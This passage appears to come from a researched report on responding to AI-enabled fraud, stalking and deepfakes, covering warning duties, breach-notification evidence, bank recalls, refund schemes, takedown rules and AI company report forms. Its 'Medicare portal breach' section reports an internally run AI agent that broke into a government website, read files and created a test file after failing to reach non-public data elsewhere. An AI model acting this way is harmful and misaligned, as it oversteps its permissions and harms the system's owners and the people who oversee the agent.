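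Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 four months after the shooting. When a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a regulated chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people, as Barry Sookman's *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026) explains. Companies would also have to disclose their criteria, if they have any, for reporting such users to the police. The bill as introduced sets no reporting threshold itself, although British Columbia's premier had called for a single national one, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). It creates no general right to sue. Fines could reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

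In September the province's attorney general also asked for a change to the Criminal Code, The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would deal with AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another. In *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada*, the law firm Gowling WLG considered the bill unlikely to become law before the end of 2026.

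A California State Assembly analysis describes a bill that would require a companion chatbot to stop if a user indicated twice within 72 hours that they intended to harm themselves or others. The chatbot could not resume until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The first warning would go to the user and include the number of a suicide and crisis line.

Courts could act before legislatures do, as California's did in 1976. The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI*, a stalking case, has asked for a warning from the company. The Tumbler Ridge families' lawsuits raise the question of what OpenAI owed to people who had never used its product.

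## Lessons from data-breach notification

No law requires AI providers to warn targets, but many countries require companies to warn people whose personal data is stolen from the company. California passed the first such law in 2002, and by 2018 every US state had one. The EU's general duty took effect with the GDPR in May 2018. Researchers have since had time to measure whether the warnings help.

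### What breach laws require

Under the GDPR, a breach is a security failure in which personal data is destroyed, lost, altered or exposed to someone who should not have it. California's narrower law applies when someone obtains computerised data without authority. It mainly covers a name combined with something a thief can use, such as a Social Security number, and usually excludes encrypted data. Which state's law applies depends on where the affected person lives, so an Oregon shop that loses a Californian's details must follow California's rules.

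| | California | GDPR | US health records (HIPAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | None | Risk for a report to the authority, high risk for a notice to individuals | No notice if the records were probably not compromised |
| Deadline for telling individuals | 30 days from discovery | Without undue delay | 60 days from discovery |
| Who else must hear | The attorney general, if over 500 residents are affected | The data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible | The health department, and the media if over 500 people are affected |
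| Penalty | Injured customers can sue | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | Fines that rise with the degree of fault |

California's 30-day limit has applied only since January 2026. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) explains that a company can take longer if the police need the delay or the company is still working out the scope of the breach. A company that only stores the data for another must tell the owner, which then notifies the people affected. LexBlog's *California amends breach notification statute* (2025) lists some of the headings a notice must use, such as "What Happened" and "What Information Was Involved". The GDPR requires similar information in plain language, including the likely consequences and a contact. If writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, the company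 can make a public announcement instead.

State laws set different harm thresholds for notification. By the end of 2009, at least 25 states required a notice whenever an unauthorised person had probably obtained the data, while others required one only if harm was likely. Requiring likely harm spares people unnecessary letters, but it lets the company that lost the data judge how serious the loss is. Hall (2026), in *Transparency, accountability and data protection*, criticises the UK's version for this reason and prefers HIPAA's fixed threshold of 500 people. But that threshold only determines how soon the health department must be told and whether the media must be told too. Patients in smaller breaches must also get a notice, and a hospital can still argue that the records were not compromised.

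### Whether identity theft fell

Lawmakers passed breach-notification laws mainly to reduce identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone's details to open accounts or spend money. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. The study used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, with 800 observations covering every state and half-year from 2002 to 2009. It compared changes in complaints between states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet done so, a method that removes lasting differences between states and national trends.

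The comparison would mislead if states passed laws because identity theft was rising there. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner or faster. They also quote Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill and attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and the quirks of a departing senator.

A more serious weakness is that the FTC's figures cover identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets. In an FTC survey the researchers cite, 56% of victims did not know how the thief had got their details. A fraud target who cannot tell whether AI wrote the messages is in much the same position.

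Later studies of identity theft mostly agree that the effect is small. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, analysed data from 2005 to 2017 with a different statistical model and found a slight reduction. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, asked which provisions matter. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a "synthetic" state, a weighted average of states without the provision that matched the adopting state's earlier trend. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after adoption.

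| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| A state's first notification law | −5.6% |
| Company must also tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for notices | −9.3% |
| Company must also tell credit agencies | −7.7% |
| Individuals can sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | about +5% |

The figures come from separate comparisons, so they can't be added together. National companies may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would make the difference between a state and its twin harder to detect. The increase in the last row could mean that too many letters make people careless, but some of it may come from people who complained to the FTC about something they would have missed without a letter. The large effect of telling a regulator is easier to explain, since regulators can investigate and customers usually can't.

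Studies disagree on whether companies lose less data under notification laws. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant fall in breaches at companies covered by the laws, which were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise. Breach counts can mislead because companies disclose more breaches once a law requires it. Romanosky and colleagues avoided using breach counts for this reason.

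Fear of losing customers was supposed to push companies to improve their security. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this at Home Depot, an American hardware chain that lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 shops that had a rival Lowe's store within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could leave only if they had an alternative nearby. They found no difference in sales over 20 weeks. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about 16%, but the data on customer visits rule out a fall in visits of much more than 5%. An AI provider would have even less reason to fear losing customers, since most of the people it warned would not be its customers.

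### What people do with a notice

Many people never learn of a breach, or forget about it. In 2021 Peter Mayer and colleagues looked up the email addresses of 413 Americans in a database of known breaches and showed them the results. The participants had been unaware of 74% of the breaches. A 2016 RAND survey of about 2,000 American adults found that 26% remembered getting a notice in the past year. Among people who had received one, 62% accepted free credit monitoring, and 11% stopped dealing with the company. People therefore act on a notice when the action is free and the company has set it up.

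Yixin Zou and colleagues examined 161 data-breach notification letters in 2019 and found most of them long and hard to read. Many said only that the recipient "may" be affected, even when the company knew that person's data was in the stolen files.

Delay further reduces the value of breach notifications. Home Depot apparently learned of its own breach only when the journalist Brian Krebs reported it, months after the theft began. In Australia, the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority announced in October 2025 that the details of applicants to a flood housing programme had ended up in ChatGPT in March, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

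The number of notices is also growing. Australian organisations reported 1,113 breaches in 2024, up from 893 the year before, according to the Australian National Audit Office. Romanosky and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fred Cate's warning that people who get too many notices stop reading them.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent broke into the government website after it tried and failed to get non-public data from a separate health agency.

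Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
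| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have been told | 92 |

According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

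If that is right, breach law did not require anyone to write to patients. Australia's scheme requires an organisation to notify individuals and the privacy regulator when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. The duty falls on the organisation holding the information, here Services Australia, and could not start before the agency knew of the intrusion. The scheme does not seem to require the intruder to disclose the breach. Hall thinks a similar breach in the UK might not have met the reporting threshold either.

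OpenAI's team recorded the incident no later than 12 August, and its email went out 29 days after that date. If the team recorded it that day, the email would have met California's 30-day limit by one day but missed the GDPR's 72-hour limit by nearly four weeks, had either applied. The Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an official inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

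Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that, according to Kwon, staff wrote to technical counterparts because they saw the matter as technical. Kwon said it would have been better to tell government officials directly. OpenAI says it now reports such incidents immediately. Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, said AI companies calling for regulation may not know how far existing law covers them.

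The delay had two causes that would also affect warnings to individuals. OpenAI did not look until weeks later, and then its message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Even after that, trained security staff needed four days to confirm that the vulnerability was real, and a private person who gets an alarming email from an AI company has no such team.

### Why breach law does not cover AI misuse

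When a scammer pastes a target's name and phone number into a chatbot, nobody has broken into the AI provider's systems. The scammer gave the provider the data, and the software processed it as designed. If he stole the data from another company, that company may have to send breach notices, but they would not mention the messages he went on to write.

The duty would also be harder to carry out. A shop that loses its customer file normally knows who is in it. An AI provider would have to pick out victims' names from conversations that also mention fictional characters, colleagues and celebrities. But breached companies can also struggle to identify the people affected. MediSecure, an Australian prescription company, lost 6.5 terabytes of data to hackers, including names, addresses and Medicare numbers. SBS's *Albanese says MediSecure hack 'very significant'* reports that the company said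 it could not identify the individuals affected because the data was too complex and the work too expensive. A provider that has a scammer's contact list in its logs is better placed to identify the people at risk than MediSecure was.

Both kinds of duty also share a weakness, because they depend on the company finding the problem. Under a breach law, the reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the breach, so a company that doesn't look for breaches has none to report.

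### A worked example

Suppose an AI provider finds that a swindler used one account to write 40,000 messages offering shares in a non-existent property fund. Most are templates or drafts that give no more than the recipient's first name. But he also pasted in contact lists and some of the replies he got, from which the provider can identify 1,200 people. It can't see which messages he sent.

Automated flags are wrong too often to justify notifying anyone. The notification deadline should run from when a trained reviewer confirms that an account was being used to prepare a fraud against identifiable people. To stop companies from leaving flags unread, the rule could also require review within, say, seven days.

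**Identification.** The provider searches only this account's logs. It finds contact details for the 1,200 recipients (900 email addresses and 300 phone numbers). For another 50 people, it has only a name and a town. It should not try to track them down, because it could easily pick the wrong person and would be compiling a profile of them, so it gives the names to the police. For everyone else who may have received a message, it publishes the wording of the scam and passes the web addresses and payment accounts in the drafts to platforms and banks. Publishing the wording corresponds to the public announcement that the GDPR allows.

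The pasted replies show how far each recipient has gone. The figures below are invented, but the groups would probably differ greatly in a real case too.

| Recipients | People | Would pay if not warned | Average loss | Share of these whom a notice stops | Loss prevented | Per notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing a payment | 20 | 50% | $10,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| Have replied | 70 | 20% | $5,000 | 50% | $35,000 | $500 |
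| No sign of a reply | 1,110 | 2% | $1,000 | 25% | $5,550 | $5 |

The first 90 people account for 94% of the loss that notices could prevent. Writing to the other 1,110 takes little effort, but it alarms many people who deleted the message long ago, and if every provider did it for every campaign, people would soon ignore the notices. Kesari's result for low-risk breaches is a reason for caution. It would be better to give the scam's text to email and phone companies, which can block it for everyone, and write to the 1,110 only if that fails.

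Thirty days is too long for someone who is about to transfer her savings. The 20 people discussing a payment need a call the same day, and the 70 who replied should hear within 72 hours. These warnings remain urgent after the account is closed, because the swindler still has everyone's contact details and can continue by hand or with another model. As in California, the police should be able to ask for a delay, but only a short one, and not for someone who is about to pay.

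**Wording.** A notice should say what the provider knows and admit what it doesn't. It should leave out the swindler's identity and his prompts. For the people who replied, it might read:

> We run an AI writing service. On 3 November someone used it to write messages to this email address in the name of "Daniel Reyes", offering shares in a property fund. We believe the offer is a fraud, and we have closed the account. We do not know what was sent to you. Do not send any money. If you have already paid, call your bank now, using the number on your card. Keep all the messages, because the police may need them.

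It has about 80 words, so she can read it in half a minute. It tells her exactly what to do, and it does not say that she "may be affected by an incident".

If the recipient has an account with the provider, the best channel is a message inside that account, since a stranger can't easily forge it. Otherwise the provider has to use the email address or phone number in the logs. For the 20 urgent cases, it should ask the police or the person's bank to call. The FBI already makes such calls in Operation Level Up. A bank can also question the transfer during the call.

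Scammers would soon copy a fraud warning from a well-known AI company. Like Apple's spyware alerts, the genuine notice should never ask the recipient to follow a link or give a password. It should also contain no attachment or phone number. It could include a reference number, which the recipient could check by typing the company's web address into a browser and entering the number on its site.

The page should confirm a notice's number only together with the address to which the provider sent it. Otherwise a swindler could put his own address on a contact list, receive a real notice and copy its number into thousands of forged ones. Some recipients will still trust a forgery or dismiss the real notice. A recipient who is unsure can still follow the advice to call her bank on the phone number on her card, because that is safe whether or not the notice is real.

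The notification design would need to change for stalking cases, because a former partner who can read the target's email would see the notice. A provider with evidence of stalking should therefore leave the warning to the police and an advocate.

### Proposals and their critics

The closest published proposal is Lior's duty for AI companies to warn the potential victims of a user's violence, discussed in the previous section. It covers one user and one or a few people in danger, so it doesn't need a system for sorting 1,200 recipients. Fraud notices could also borrow from how security researchers report software flaws. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, recommend that AI developers learn from the transparency practices of computer security. One of these is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the software's maker privately, then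 publishes the flaw after allowing time for a fix. For a scam, the provider would first tell the recipients, banks and platforms, then publish the details after giving them time to act. Unlike a software flaw, a fraud in progress may leave them only hours.

Some criticisms of breach notices would also apply to notices of AI misuse. Cate argued that if breaches cause harm, a notice is too little and shifts the burden to someone else, and that if they don't, it is a waste of money. An AI-misuse notice also leaves the target to act, but the harm is usually more immediate than the possible misuse of a stolen card number, and one phone call may prevent it.

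Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin objected that businesses already bore most of the cost of identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues cite industry surveys from 2003 to 2006 that put the share at about 90%. This argument is much weaker for the frauds in the example, because a bank normally refunds a charge its customer never made, but someone tricked into sending money often has to bear the loss.

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that data security law concentrates on the companies that suffer breaches and neglects those that make vulnerable software. A duty to notify targets of AI misuse would have the opposite bias, because it would fall on the company whose tool the fraudster used. It would also depend on that company keeping logs, so a provider that deletes everything would not have to warn anyone. A law could require providers to keep the records of accounts they ban for fraud, but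 they would then store more of the targets' personal data.

Kesari suggests that states experiment with measures that do not rely on people to act on a notice, such as automatic enrollment in identity-theft protection. In the fraud example, the provider could send the swindler's account details to the banks, which could hold any transfer to those accounts even if the target never opened the email. A bank would need some assurance that the provider was right before it froze a customer's payment. The holds could also block the income of an honest business whose details a swindler had pasted into a chat.

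## Reporting to banks, police and platforms

Few targets get a warning, so they usually have to make the first report themselves. A target who has just sent money should call their bank before doing anything else, because scammers move money on quickly. Someone in physical danger should call the police first.

### Recalling a bank transfer

Victims should call the bank that sent the money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises them to ask for a recall or reversal of the payment, along with a "Hold Harmless Letter" or letter of indemnity. In this letter, the sending bank promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if the recall turns out to be a mistake, which makes it less risky for the receiving bank to freeze a customer's account.

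The target should file a complaint with the FBI's IC3 the same day, giving the bank names, account numbers, amounts and dates. If the case meets its criteria, IC3's Recovery Asset Team contacts the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. If the money has already moved to a second account and the team knows which one, the team can ask that bank too. For transfers abroad, it works with the US Treasury's financial crimes unit and FBI offices in other countries.

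| Transfers in 2025 | Cases | Amount sent | Amount frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| To other countries | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |
| Victims aged 60 and over (included above) | 642 | $65 million | $33 million | 50% |

The 58% applies only to cases that the team took up, about one in every 259 complaints. The frozen money was 3% of all losses reported to IC3 that year. The average case involved about $298,000, 14 times the average loss per complaint, so the table is little help in predicting how a $5,000 transfer would fare. Freezing money also doesn't return it to the victim.

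The process works through banks, but $11.4 billion of the losses reported in 2025, more than half the total, involved cryptocurrency. Someone who sent cryptocurrency to a scammer has no receiving bank to contact. She should still call her own bank, which may be able to stop a transfer that has not yet reached the exchange, and then call the exchange.

Filing a complaint with IC3 can help even when other attempts to recover money have failed. In August 2025 some home buyers wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email that appeared to come from their lawyers. They told their bank, and the real lawyers tried to contact the receiving bank without success. After the buyers filed a complaint, IC3's team reached that bank, which still had the full amount.

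A complaint can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from an elderly house buyer in Missouri. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment and the sending bank recalled it.

### Refunds in the United Kingdom

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer, a crime known as *authorised push payment* fraud. Ramsey's article for the consumer group Which?, *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, sets out the terms. The bank should pay within five business days in all but exceptional cases. The maximum refund is £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost. The bank can deduct up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable,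 and it can refuse a customer who was complicit or especially careless.

The customer has 13 months from the last payment to claim from her own bank. She has to show that she was deceived, but it doesn't matter whether a person or a chatbot did it. A woman who loses £12,000 to a romance scam would get back at least £11,900, while one who loses £120,000 would get back no more than £85,000.

The scheme does not cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency, so it would not have helped most users of the dating apps described earlier, who bought coins inside an app. They would have had to dispute the charge with their card company or ask the app store for a refund.

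Figures from the Payment Systems Regulator, PSR (2026), show how the scheme performed in its first 18 months.

| Measure, October 2024 to March 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims | 438,300 |
| Claims within the rules | 301,500 (69%) |
| Share of the money lost in those claims that banks returned | 88% (£316 million) |
| Claims closed within five business days | 82% |
| Claims closed within 35 business days | 98% |
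| Claims that banks rejected because the customer took too little care | 3% |

Banks returned about £1,050 per eligible claim on average, so most claims must be fairly small. That makes the high refund rate less reassuring for someone who has lost her life savings. The rules did not cover the other 31% of claims, such as disputes with genuine traders.

The PSR commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). According to the PSR, it found that the share of all claims that banks refund had risen from 54% to 65%. It also estimated that the policy had cut losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. The firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most, which suggests that having to pay refunds gave them a reason to prevent fraud.

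UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that the review undercounts frauds that victims discover late. Romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what has happened. The objection is reasonable, though the banks pay for the refunds. The review found no evidence for some banks' warning that customers would become careless. It did find that banks apply the rules differently, so two people with the same story can get different answers.

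### Police and fraud centres

IC3 looks for patterns among complaints and passes them to law enforcement agencies. It receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, so most complainants are unlikely to get a call from an agent. Besides the payment details, the FBI wants the name of the scammer or company, how and when they made contact, and a thorough description of the victim's dealings with them, according to the Columbus Banner Press, a local newspaper.

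Complaints are most useful when combined, because together they can reveal total losses that no individual victim could know. In 2025 the FBI's San Diego office used complaints to identify more than 500 suspected or confirmed victims of one network, with losses of over $40 million, before police arrested alleged members. Indian police raided a call centre in Noida after IC3 complaints linked it to $48.7 million in losses.

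The FTC collects fraud reports at ReportFraud.ftc.gov and adds them to a database that other law enforcement agencies can search, but it does not resolve individual cases. IC3 is therefore the better first choice for someone who recently made a bank transfer, and the FTC report can wait until the next day.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, victims report to Report Fraud, the national service that replaced Action Fraud. The City of London Police runs it and sends cases with promising leads to other forces. Victims in Scotland report to Police Scotland. A report to the national service is not a refund claim, so victims who want a refund also need to contact their bank.

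The FBI's count of AI-related complaints depends on what complainants write, so a target who suspects AI should say so and explain why. "It was my grandson's voice, but he was at school" gives an investigator more information than "AI scam". The target should also separate the facts from the suspicion, because an investigator can check a phone number but may never find out what software the caller used.

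IC3 also takes complaints about harassment and stalking, which rose by 85% between 2024 and 2025. Local police matter more to stalking victims, though, because they can visit, make arrests and seize phones. Victims can bring the log and screenshots that victim-support bodies recommend, and ask for a reference number so that later incidents can be added to the same file.

She should also ask the police to secure online records early. Under the Stored Communications Act, American investigators can require an online service to preserve a user's records for 90 days, and renew the request for another 90, while they seek a warrant. Even if the act does not cover chatbots, an AI company may agree to keep the records.

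### Notices to platforms in the EU

Removing a fake profile or picture may also remove the evidence, so the target should take screenshots and note the web address before reporting it to the platform. If the picture is an intimate image of a child, she should note only the address and leave the picture to the police, since keeping a copy is a crime in most countries.

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content. The report should give the content's exact address, an explanation of why it is illegal, the sender's name and email address, and a statement that the sender believes the report is accurate. The service must confirm receipt, then tell the sender its decision and how to challenge it. If a larger platform rejects the report, the sender has at least six months to file a free internal complaint.

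The act sets no deadline in hours, but it requires platforms to decide "in a timely manner" and to remove illegal content "expeditiously" once they know about it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined about 513,000 removals of illegal content by five platforms in 2024. The items had typically been online for days or weeks, and some for months. These delays were measured from posting and include the time before anyone complained, so a platform could have responded within a day of the notice and still show a long delay.

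The audit is also limited because it covers only removals that platforms labelled illegal, and they attribute more than 99% of their removals to their own terms of service. Platforms also differ in how much they record. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that Pinterest has about two entries in the EU's database for each monthly user, while X has one for roughly every 300.

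Truong and colleagues also simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removing a post within hours greatly reduced how many people saw it, while removing it after a couple of weeks made almost no difference. Real networks are more complicated, but a target has good reason to send the notice on the day she finds the post, even if she explains only briefly why it is illegal.

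An organisation with *trusted flagger* status can help, because platforms must prioritise its notices. National regulators grant the status to bodies with expertise in particular kinds of illegal content. In interviews for *There is literally zero funding* (2026), one flagger reported a very high success rate but said copyright cases are more clear-cut than others. Another found platforms slow to delete accounts that only link to illegal content elsewhere. A third said disappearing content on Instagram is hard to report or document, so the target's screenshot may be the only record.

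### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate picture or video published without the depicted person's consent, along with any identical copies they know of. The act became law in May 2025, and platforms have had to comply since 19 May 2026. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) confirms that the rule covers "digital forgeries" made with AI as well as real pictures, so the target doesn't have to prove which kind it is. The act also makes publishing such pictures a crime.

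The clock starts only with a valid request. As Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains, a request must contain four things:

- a physical or electronic signature of the person depicted, or of someone acting for her
- enough information to find the picture, such as its web address
- a short statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication
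- her contact details.

If she sends this at nine on a Monday morning, the platform has until nine on Wednesday to remove the picture. She should save the confirmation number or a screenshot of the completed form. If the picture is still online after that deadline, she can report the platform at TakeItDown.ftc.gov. On the FTC form, she enters the platform's name, where the picture appears and what happened when she asked for its removal. One report can cover up to five pictures on the same platform, and she can choose how much to reveal about herself. The FTC uses these reports to act against platforms and does not remove pictures itself.

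The right form can be hard to find. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 services just before the law's deadline. All but Apple had some way to report such images, but Bluesky's was filed under "Adult content" and open only to people with an account. Advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down in search results, so starting from the platform's own help pages is safer.

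The FTC has prepared to enforce the rule but appears not to have sued or fined any platform under it. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. In May the agency sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and the day after the deadline it announced warnings to 12 unnamed "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. The Record's *FTC warns 12 major tech firms of violating Take It Down Act* mixes up the two groups, but ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* and *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from the American campaign group NCOSE, distinguish them.

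A large company has reason to take a removal request seriously, but a site that exists to publish sexual deepfakes may not. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one such site that, as far as the researchers know, honours no removal requests. Search engines can still make these sites harder to find. Google, for example, has a form for people to report pictures that falsely show them in a sexual act. If Google removes a picture, it no longer appears in search results, but it remains on the site.

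Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that the short deadline, the fines and the platforms' immunity for good-faith mistakes encourage them to remove whatever anyone reports. She worries that people will use the rule against trans people, political speech and sex workers who consented to publication. Such mistakes are hard to remedy because a person whose lawful picture disappears can't claim damages from a platform that acted in good faith. The same incentive makes platforms more likely to remove a fake quickly when the person it depicts reports it.

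### How image matching works

The 48-hour rule begins after publication, but StopNCII.org can act before. It is a free service for adults, run by the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, that helps platforms recognise a picture without ever receiving it. The FTC recommends it to victims in any country. It works like this:

1. The target opens the site on the device where she has the picture, selects "Create Your Case" and chooses the file.
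2. Software on her device shrinks the picture to a small grey version and describes its pattern of light and dark in 256 ones and zeros. This is the *fingerprint*, and the picture itself stays on the device.
3. StopNCII shares the fingerprint with the platforms that take part.
4. When someone uploads a picture to one of those platforms, the platform computes its fingerprint in the same way and counts how many of the 256 positions differ.
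5. If the two are close enough, the platform treats the upload as a match and can block it.

The perceptual hashes of two unrelated pictures differ by chance in about 128 of their 256 positions. The usual threshold for a match is 31 or fewer differences. A shrunk or compressed copy of a picture normally stays within that limit, but it would not match the exact hash in a provenance record.

Heavy cropping or mirroring can change an image so much that its fingerprint no longer counts as a match. StopNCII uses an exact hash for videos, so it may miss a copy that an app has compressed again. Platforms that do not take part will not check for the fingerprint.

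Fingerprinting works less well against AI fakes, because each fingerprint identifies one picture and someone with a nudify program can make a new fake of the same woman in a minute, with a different fingerprint. She also needs a copy to create the fingerprint, so she cannot block a fake she has never seen. The service therefore suits extortion best, since a blackmailer usually sends the victim the picture to frighten her, and she can fingerprint it before he publishes anything. For pictures of people under 18, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service.

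### Who reports and who does not

Most victims of fraud and stalking do not report it to the police. In a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, 14% of people who had lost money to personal fraud said they had told the police. In the bureau's 2019 survey, 29% of stalking victims said they had. Both surveys predate today's chatbots and voice cloning, which may have raised or lowered these shares. People who have not realised that their partner was invented are harder to persuade that a crime happened.

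Estimates of unreported losses are much rougher. Americans reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2025, 25% more than in 2024 (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026, *Scams in the US are at a record high*). The FTC estimates that true losses in 2024 were close to $200 billion, about 16 times the reported amount. The headline of Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), a version of the same investigation, gives estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The range is wide because each estimate multiplies reported losses by a guess about victims who don't report.

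An investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme FRONTLINE helps explain why people stay silent. Its reporters interviewed 58 people who had each lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million. All said they felt alone and confused afterwards, and friends and family ridiculed many of them. Those who went to the police often felt dismissed. Only one got any money back, in a settlement with her bank. The 58 are not a random sample, and people whose bank quickly recalled a transfer may have had less reason to talk to reporters.

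A widower called Simon lost $800,000 to "Emily", whom he had met online. He says the police told him to kiss the money goodbye. He asked reporters not to print his full name because he had not told most of his family. The reporters used leaked documents and the addresses of the cryptocurrency accounts to trace Emily and the money to a scam compound in Myanmar. This did not recover Simon's savings, but a report that seems pointless to the victim may still contain what an investigator needs.

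Other victims fear that reporting will make things worse. Debra Fox, who lost $58,000 in a romance scam, says a bank employee told her that she would be responsible for any fraud linked to her accounts and any legal fees. Susan Bivins, a retired nurse, emptied her retirement accounts for a man posing as a federal agent and then owed $80,000 in tax on the withdrawals. A bill in Congress would let victims deduct such losses again.

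Shame is probably strongest where the threat involves sexual pictures. IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, and the FBI says that shame, fear and confusion often prevent victims from asking for help. A target who feels unable to talk to the police can start with StopNCII, without sending it the picture.

### Recovery scams

After Simon reported the fraud, someone offered, for a fee, to connect him with the Secret Service to recover his losses. This is a *recovery scam*, in which a swindler promises to get back money the victim has already lost. IC3 received 10,516 complaints about such scams in 2025, with reported losses of $1.4 billion. That is about $133,000 per complaint, more than six times the average for all complaints, though some victims may have included their original loss in the amount they reported.

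Recovery scammers can pick out victims who are likely to pay. The original scammers know who their victims are, how much money they had and what they believe. They can return offering to recover the money, or sell the victims' details to someone else. Desperate victims may also reveal their loss by asking for help on social media. With a chatbot, the same scammer can pose as a romantic partner and later as an investigator without the two sounding alike.

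Companies that operate openly can mislead victims too. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted a "sextortion relief" business at the request of the FTC (2026), which alleges that the business misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks.

The police, IC3 and the FTC do not charge victims for taking a report or returning money. Targets should refuse anyone who asks for an advance fee, a "tax" on recovered funds or access to an account. A real lawyer may charge for advice but can't honestly guarantee to recover cryptocurrency. If someone claims to be working on a target's case, she can check by calling the agency and giving the reference from her original report.

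## Reporting to AI companies and AI incident databases

Banks, police and platforms can stop a payment or take down a picture, but only the AI company can search its logs for the conversation behind the harm and close the user's account. Large providers accept some reports from non-customers, but most of their forms are better suited to someone who has found offensive content on the company's own site than to someone who has received a threatening letter on her phone.

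### What the report forms ask for

OpenAI's *Report Content* form asks for the content's web address, if it has one, and any other helpful information. A reporter who thinks the content is illegal should explain why and, if possible, name the law. Anyone can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link*. OpenAI keeps the report confidential and says the sender should get an acknowledgement. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company will tell reporters, "as appropriate", whether it took action.

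If OpenAI acts against the content, it also notifies the owner. A stalker who gets the notice can probably guess who complained, even though OpenAI doesn't name her. A target who is being stalked should talk to an advocate or the police before she files the form.

Google has a form for reporting pictures and videos that use a person's likeness and were made with its AI tools. The person depicted must be an adult with a personal Google account and pass a selfie check. She uploads one picture or video, and she can't submit the complaint if Google's system determines that its AI did not make the file. Google doesn't accept audio, so the form can't be used to report a cloned voice. She gets a confirmation but no updates on the investigation. For text, Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* explains that the button for reporting a legal problem is below Gemini's answer.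 Only the person using Gemini sees it there.

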